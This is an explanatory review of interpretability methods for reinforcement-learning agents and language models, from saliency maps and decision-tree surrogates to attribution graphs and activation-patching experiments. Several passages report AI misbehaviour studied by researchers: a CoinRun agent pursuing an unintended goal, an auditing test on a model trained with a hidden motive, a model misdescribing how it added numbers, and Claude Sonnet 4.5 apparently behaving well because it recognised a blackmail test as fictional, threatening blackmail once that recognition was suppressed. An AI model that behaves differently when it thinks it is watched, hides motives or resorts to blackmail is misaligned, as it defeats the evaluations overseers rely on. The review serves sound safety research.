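Input scores for one action can't show where a series of actions is leading. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

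A saliency map of the agent picking up a key would probably highlight the key in both kinds of maze. The map would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the agent treated the key as a means of opening a chest or as a goal in itself. It would also miss delayed consequences, since the agent gets no reward for a key until it reaches a chest many moves later. Nor would it show plans, such as a route that passes a chest on the way to the next key.

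### Clips of important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, summarises an agent's behaviour in a short video. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the summary is a fixed number of clips, each showing a few consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. The method looks for states where the choice of action matters most. It measures this by the gap between the best and worst action values:

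$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

On an empty road, a self-driving car's three possible actions might have values of 10, 10 and 9, a gap of 1. With a lorry approaching, the values might be 10, 2 and −50, a gap of 60, so the summary would include this situation. To avoid repetition, the method compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important one. HIGHLIGHTS needs the agent's action values as well as recordings, so it is not fully model-agnostic.

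*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that this measure favours extreme situations, where the agent could do far worse than its best action. This focus is useful when mistakes are dangerous, but it can leave out most of what the agent does. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents that act alike in the extreme situations may also get similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. A clip shows only what the agent did, so viewers have to work out the strategy themselves.

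### A decision tree that imitates the agent

A surrogate policy is a simpler policy that imitates the agent. VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), uses a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, ending in an action.

1. Let the agent play, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Draw a sample from these records that favours states where a mistake would be costly, and train a tree on it.
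3. Let the tree play, and record what the agent would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the collection, train a new tree, and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake may reach states that the agent never visits, and it would otherwise have no examples to follow there. The weight in step 2 is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

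If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, $V(s)$ equals $\max_a Q(s,a)$, and the weight is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses. In the driving example, the state with the lorry would count 60 times as much as the empty road. If an agent has no action values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of its action probabilities instead. VIPER therefore needs the agent's action values or probabilities as well as a record of its moves.

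VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the original networks' perfect scores on three tasks, including Atari Pong. For Pong, the tree received object positions instead of screen pixels. On a simpler version of Pong, software checked whether the tree could ever lose and found a case in which it did. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the software proved that the tree never loses.

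The proof covers the tree but not the network it imitates. That is enough if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, but someone who keeps using the network has no such guarantee. Large trees are also hard to use. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees by hand, even though the rules behind each action are available.

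### Expected rewards divided by type

Reward decomposition divides an action value by the kind of reward the agent expects. If $C$ is the set of reward types, then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose an agent controlling a tank in a war game values attacking one fort at 60 and another at 50. The first value might consist of +90 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to allies, and the second of +50 and 0. A bar chart of these numbers would show that the agent expects the first attack to hurt its allies, but that the extra damage to enemies outweighs this harm. The bars cover all future rewards, so they include some delayed consequences, but they don't show which later actions would bring those rewards.

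This method must be built into training. The designers choose the reward types, and the agent receives a separate reward and learns a separate value for each type. Nobody can recover the bars from an ordinary agent's actions, or from a value estimate learned only as a total.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a game like the one above, in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decisions. They predicted each choice before seeing it. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

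Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The conference version of the study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues' *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), gives a p-value of 0.005 for this difference. It also compares everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012), and does the same for saliency maps (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they don't establish that either one works alone.

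Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with no explanations made the best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On four other decisions, at least 75% of the group with no explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could do little to improve predictions.

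The reward bars did expose a fault. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and its value estimates still included the penalties for those attacks.

However, the scoring can't show whether the explanations would reveal an agent with the wrong goal. Participants earned most of the credit by mentioning four things the designers wanted the agent to do, such as maximising its score and attacking enemies rather than allies. Someone who guessed the designers' intentions would have scored well.

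### Putting behaviour into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combined a surrogate policy with a language model.

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent, using a procedure like VIPER's but without action values.
2. For the action to be explained, follow the tree from its first question to the action. The answers along the way form a decision path, such as "room 3 is unexplored" and "there is no rubble here".
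3. Give a language model the path, a description of the environment and some examples, and have it explain the action in ordinary language.

The method needs only states and actions, but a fixed set of recordings may not be enough, because training also uses the agent's choices in states that the tree reaches. The method also needs a structured description of each state and can't work directly from images.

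Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' policies by hand so they would know the correct explanations. "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, "search" agents explored every room first, and "fixed" agents followed a set route and ignored everything else. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy in its explanations when it received the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or neither. In the ambiguous cases, the agent's action was consistent with both searching and rescuing.

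| Agent and situation | Decision path | Sample of behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, target several steps away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, target several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Each figure for the rescue and search agents comes from only 20 explanations, but the pattern is clear. Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, as the task description suggested. It identified the agent's goal correctly when the agent was rescuing people but was almost always wrong when the agent was following a fixed route.

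The decision path did not prevent every error. For search agents with a target several steps away, 75% of the explanations named the wrong target. When GPT-4 used its own explanations to predict an agent's next move, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in most situations, but only 40% of the time when a rescue agent was about to complete its current task. The path contains the rules for the current action but often has no information about what comes next.

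In the user study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They predicted correctly significantly more often with explanations based on decision paths than with no explanation, the path written in template sentences, or explanations based on samples of behaviour. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times higher, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which comparison produced which figure. Accuracy was not significantly different with a human expert's explanations, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the results differed in only 16 pairs of answers.

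Participants did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on samples of behaviour, even though the path-based ones led to much better predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway. The path-based explanations also contained far fewer invented details. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between which details participants marked as false and which were actually false. They conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish this, since its standard error allows for anything from a negative relationship to a strong positive one.

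A language model can also summarise a whole policy. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 games per agent, converted them to text and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the agent's behaviour. The summaries covered about 81% of the points that experts made after watching the agents, and the experts confirmed about 82% of the summaries' points, counting partial matches as half. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% considered the text better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent. But when asked to pick out the agent from three videos, participants who had read the text did no better than those who had watched the HIGHLIGHTS video. For one agent, the readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

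Other studies have found mistakes similar to GPT-4's assumption that an agent is doing its job. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that models' beliefs about the best behaviour may influence their accounts of what an agent did. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had three language models explain an agent that matched electricity generation to demand on the German grid. Each model explained 20 cases in which the agent took an objectively wrong action, and justified the action in 80% to 95% of them. When the researchers corrupted the agent's data, none of 30 explanations flagged a problem, although the corruption shifted the agent's estimate by only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus,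 and newer ones may be more critical.

### Finding an unintended goal

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment provides a harder test. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was pursuing a different goal from the one its designers had rewarded.

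In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level require the same actions, so an explanation based on those levels alone is unlikely to distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues did not test the explanation methods, so the last column of the table is a deduction from how the methods work.

| Approach | Access needed | Likely result with the coin always at the end |
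|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Recorded play and action values | Clips of jumps and dangers, or of the agent reaching the coin |
| VIPER | Action values or probabilities, and the agent's choices in new states | A tree that may ask about the coin, the wall or neither |
| Reward decomposition | Control over training | One bar, labelled "coin" |
| Decision path in words | States and actions, including choices in new states | A sentence about whichever feature the tree happened to use |

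Reward decomposition could be misleading, because its labels come from the rewards the designers chose. CoinRun rewards only the coin, so all expected reward would be labelled "coin". Yet the agent's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference when the coin was visible. A high expected "coin" reward beside a bare wall would be a clue, but only in a level where someone had moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues also made gradient heat maps of the value estimate, which highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin.

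An explanation of the value estimate can also give a wrong picture of the policy. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The value estimate had apparently become tied to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars both depend on value estimates, so they could be misleading in the same way when an agent learns its policy separately. Anderson and colleagues' tank did not have this problem because it chose actions directly from its values.

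Moving the coin revealed the unintended goal without any explanation method. This test requires only the ability to run the agent in an altered environment, so it is model-agnostic. It also suggests a remedy, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Knowing what to move is harder in a complicated environment, where many things accompany the reward and an investigator may not suspect the right one.

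In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred participants saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and chose among the four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

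| Explanation | Correct goal identified |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |

The video's advantage suggests that seeing what happens next matters more than knowing which parts of the screen affected one action. Even so, only 45% of answers based on the video correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life. Answers based on the forecast of rewards were somewhat more accurate for that agent, at 50.5%, because only that agent had negative rewards, but they were close to chance for the other three goals. Participants who were very confident in an answer based on the next action were right only 21% of the time.

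A real investigation would be even harder, because the investigator would not have a list of possible goals that includes the right one. For the CoinRun agent, they would probably suggest the coin first.

### Logs of language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as web search, files and other software. They leave a log, or execution trace, of what they did, what the tools returned and often the model's written reasoning. Anyone with the log can study it without access to the model.

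*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared input scores with a checklist applied to such logs. The scores gave stable rankings of features for ordinary predictions (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the researchers needed the checklist to reliably find where an agent's run had gone wrong. One common problem, losing track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as frequent in failed runs as in successful ones. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that losing track caused the failures.

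Other researchers look for patterns across many runs. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compares the sequences of thoughts, actions and results in several programming agents. *ATLAS* (2026), by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, converts logs into a diagram of states and transitions meant to show an agent's strategy, much as a surrogate policy does. They have applied it to one agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses, in what they call a proof of concept.

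Most of this work is for developers who want to find faults. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, instead wrote explanations for users. Their method first divides the user's request into requirements that can be checked separately. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel that accepts dogs and costs less than £100, the dog policy and the price are two requirements. At each step, the method then records three things about each requirement:

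- whether the agent's next action treats it as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it
- whether information returned by the tools supports it

A language model proposes these entries, and conventional software rejects any that don't point to supporting text in the log. The three yes-or-no entries can combine in eight ways, four of which are mismatches between what the agent did and the evidence it had. If the agent books a room after checking the price but not the dog policy, the report marks the dog policy requirement as settled without evidence. Another language model then turns the report into a short explanation.

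Vineis and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks with three types of agent. People and language models judged its explanations more faithful and complete than those of a language model simply asked to explain the log. The method's structure probably helps because long logs are difficult to diagnose. Vineis and colleagues cite TRAIL, a 2025 collection of logs in which leading language models of the time did not reliably find the errors that people had marked.

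"Faithful" here means faithful to the log. The method doesn't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct, and a mismatch doesn't prove the agent made an error. Nor can the method recover causes missing from the log, and the agent's written reasoning may omit them, as it did in the tests with planted hints. Suppose the hotel agent always chose the first result that met the user's requirements, and its log showed that it had checked each requirement. The report would contain no mismatches, whether the agent was looking for the best room or just taking the first suitable one. To find out which, someone would have to reorder the results and run the agent again.

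## What has opening up the model shown that outside methods have not?

White-box researchers have found evidence of routes that an agent considered and abandoned, and of words that a language model had selected but not yet written. A log can't show either. Their best evidence comes from changing a network's internal activations and checking whether its output changes as predicted. The logic is the same as removing words from a prompt, except that the change happens inside the model.

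### Sparse features

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It converts a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original list as $\hat{x}$. In its standard form, training minimises

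$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1,\qquad f(x)=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e),\quad \hat{x}=W_d f(x)+b_d .$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The autoencoder learns the numbers in $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a sparse feature, which researchers label by reading the passages that activate it. If those passages all concern Texas, researchers call it a "Texas" feature.

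### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method came from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

1. Train a set of sparse features to replace the parts of the model that process each token separately. For Haiku, this took 30 million features.
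2. Run a prompt through the original model. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Starting from one output token, calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, and how much earlier features contributed to those.
4. Discard the minor connections and group related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
5. Suppress or add features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

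Step 5 is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the model. For example, Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted "California" features for the "Texas" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Deleting "Dallas" from the prompt would have shown that the word mattered, but not that the model used an intermediate step.

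### A rhyme selected in advance

Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which generates one token at a time, to write most of the line before the rhyme was determined.

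When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

Two results count against the simpler explanation that adding a "rabbit" feature makes the word more likely wherever it is added. In the carrot poem, changing the features affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

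The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model chose the rhyme early or late. Changing "grab it" in the prompt would show that the rhyme depended on the first line, but not when the model chose it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the replacement model lacked the right features or the model had not planned ahead. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The poems are good evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme, but they don't establish how often it does.

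### Addition by a method the model does not describe

To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two sets of features in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The same features were active when it produced the answer it was explaining, so it had not switched to the school method.

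Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A planted-cue test would not have detected the mismatch, because the model misdescribed its calculation rather than leaving out a cue.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where few people would have thought to look for addition. The model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998.

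### Doubts about sparse features

Attribution graphs are only as good as the features they contain. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2. Some requests tried to evade safety training with tricks that were absent from the detectors' training examples.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A classifier that used only one sparse feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder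 had discarded relevant information. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this and other negative findings.

Smith and colleagues did find the features useful for noticing accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

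Probes have one advantage in this comparison, because they learn from examples already labelled "harmful" or "harmless". An autoencoder needs no labels and may reveal something that nobody thought to look for, and Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for investigating unexplained failures. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a broader change in the Google DeepMind team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to projects it could test on current ones. Anthropic kept working on sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new type.

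### Translating activations into words

Two methods from 2026 produce words instead of features that a researcher has to label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate.

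*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor with the descriptions but no access to the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, the rate was under 3%, even with other white-box tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

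The descriptions can also be false. One referred to a white jacket that the text never mentioned. Anyone can check that kind of claim against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. In a summer 2026 experiment, other researchers found that training made initially fairly plausible descriptions less plausible, lowering the score from 21% to 7.6%. They said this would cast doubt on the method if it held at larger scale.

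Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the other method, the J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word later. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

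In another test, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage evidently drew on different information about the language than the other two tasks did. Changing the prompt could not have revealed this difference, because translating the passage into French would have affected all three tasks.

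The J-lens can also help explain why a model behaves well in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a simulation that gave it the opportunity, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. After the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, and each word it writes affects what follows.

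Outside researchers repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced some of the results but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. The J-lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers examined an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues later found an agent pursuing an unintended goal. The 2020 agent's network received one small picture of the screen at a time and estimated the agent's chance of finishing the level. The researchers grouped the activations in one of the network's middle layers into a few components and found that many corresponded to types of object, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They calculated how much each component raised or lowered the estimate.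 This method showed where the important pixels were, as an ordinary saliency map does, and also what the network had taken them for. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it ignore the buzzsaw component. Over 10,000 levels, the percentage the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2% of levels by hitting one, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

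The researchers also proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are varied enough, which they called the diversity hypothesis. An agent can memorise a few levels, but when it trains on many it needs features that work in new places. To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. The table gives averages over two training runs and both judges.

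| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judges disagreed widely about some agents. They could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is correct, agents trained in narrow environments will be harder to explain by examining their internals.

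Finding a component that detects coins does not show that the agent is trying to reach them, so an investigator would still have to move the coin to find out.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance. Outside tests had already suggested that such agents plan, because they solve more puzzles when forced to wait before moving, but some other learned strategy could also have caused this improvement.

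The agent's network stored 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that used only the board, so the network must have contained information about the agent's future moves.

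When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, a route appeared, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. The predictions became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait for five steps. Running a copy of the agent in a copy of the game would also show the route it eventually takes, but not the routes it abandons.

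To find out whether these internal routes influenced the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally chose the short one. They then changed the stored numbers $g_{x,y}$ for selected squares:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k .$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights that the probe uses to recognise answer $k$. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to squares at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random lists of similar size instead.

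| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied greatly, and the 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but the gap in the third layer is too large for either fact to explain. This result is much better evidence of planning than a saliency map could provide, because the researchers predicted a whole series of moves and then produced it.

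The probes were easy to build because each position in the network corresponded to a square of the board. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and another game, but it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually build them by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to produce movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether concepts from the original training still influence the movements.

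Part of each layer produces a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers, $\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$, where the weights $f_i(x)$ depend on the input $x$. Each list $w_i$ favours certain words. Häon and colleagues chose lists that favour words such as "slow" and set their weights to a constant while the robot was working.

In simulation, the "fast" group produced movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" group, though the effect was negligible in some settings. With a real robot arm, the "low" group made the arm carry a toy lower, and its effect was larger than that of adding the word "low" to the instruction. The "high" group made little difference.

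The results for speed on the real arm are weaker. The "slow" group made the model's proposed movements smaller, but the arm carried out only the unaltered model's movements during this test. The researchers had also trained the model on demonstrations that varied in height and speed, which may have made it easier to steer. They warn that a list associated with "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

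Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions in five ways, such as substituting a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the instruction. They then used activation patching, which restores a layer's original activations while the model processes the altered instruction. If this makes the predicted movement more accurate, the layer carries information that the alteration had removed.

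Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but comparatively weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. Someone could discover this weak reaction without opening up the models, by changing the instructions and recording the predicted movements. The white-box analysis also showed where in the models the words had their effect. In GR00T, this was mainly in early layers that receive information from the part of the model that processes language and images. In π0.5, it was in the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that their experiments show whether language influences a movement, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

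### What each finding required

The table compares the access behind these findings with what an outsider could learn about the same behaviour.

| White-box finding | Access needed | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme selected at the line break | Reading and changing activations | Which rhyme the model writes |
| Addition in two parallel parts | Reading and changing activations | Whether the sum is right, and how the model says it got it |
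| CoinRun object detectors | Activations, gradients and editable weights | Which obstacles the agent hits, and whether it follows a moved coin |
| Sokoban routes | Reading and changing activations, plus recorded games | The route taken, and whether waiting helps |
| "Slow" and "low" in a robot model | Weights, and changing activations | Whether adding the word changes the movement |
| Layers sensitive to an instruction | Reading and changing activations | Which changes to the instruction matter |

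Long outputs are still hard to explain, even with access to the model's internals. An attribution graph starts from a single token, so Lindsey and colleagues needed separate graphs for "rabbit" and "like". A 500-token answer would need 500 graphs, and someone would still have to work out how they fit together. Wulff and Cangelosi likewise analysed separate moments from recorded robot tasks. The Sokoban experiment is an exception, because probes predicted the agent's behaviour for the rest of the game and interventions changed whole solutions.

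Users of a commercial model usually can't see or change its activations, and many outside auditors can't either, but both can alter prompts, plant cues and compare answers. Anthropic's researchers produced the findings about Claude described here. Anthropic has released code for both of its 2026 methods, but outsiders can apply it only to models whose weights they have.

Comparisons between models also depend on outside methods. A layer in π0.5 has no exact counterpart in GR00T, and a white-box method that applies to both may be more reliable on one than the other. Wulff and Cangelosi tried a faster version of activation patching that uses gradients to estimate the results. The estimates closely matched the exact results for GR00T but not for π0.5. Both models received the same altered instructions, so their responses can be compared directly.
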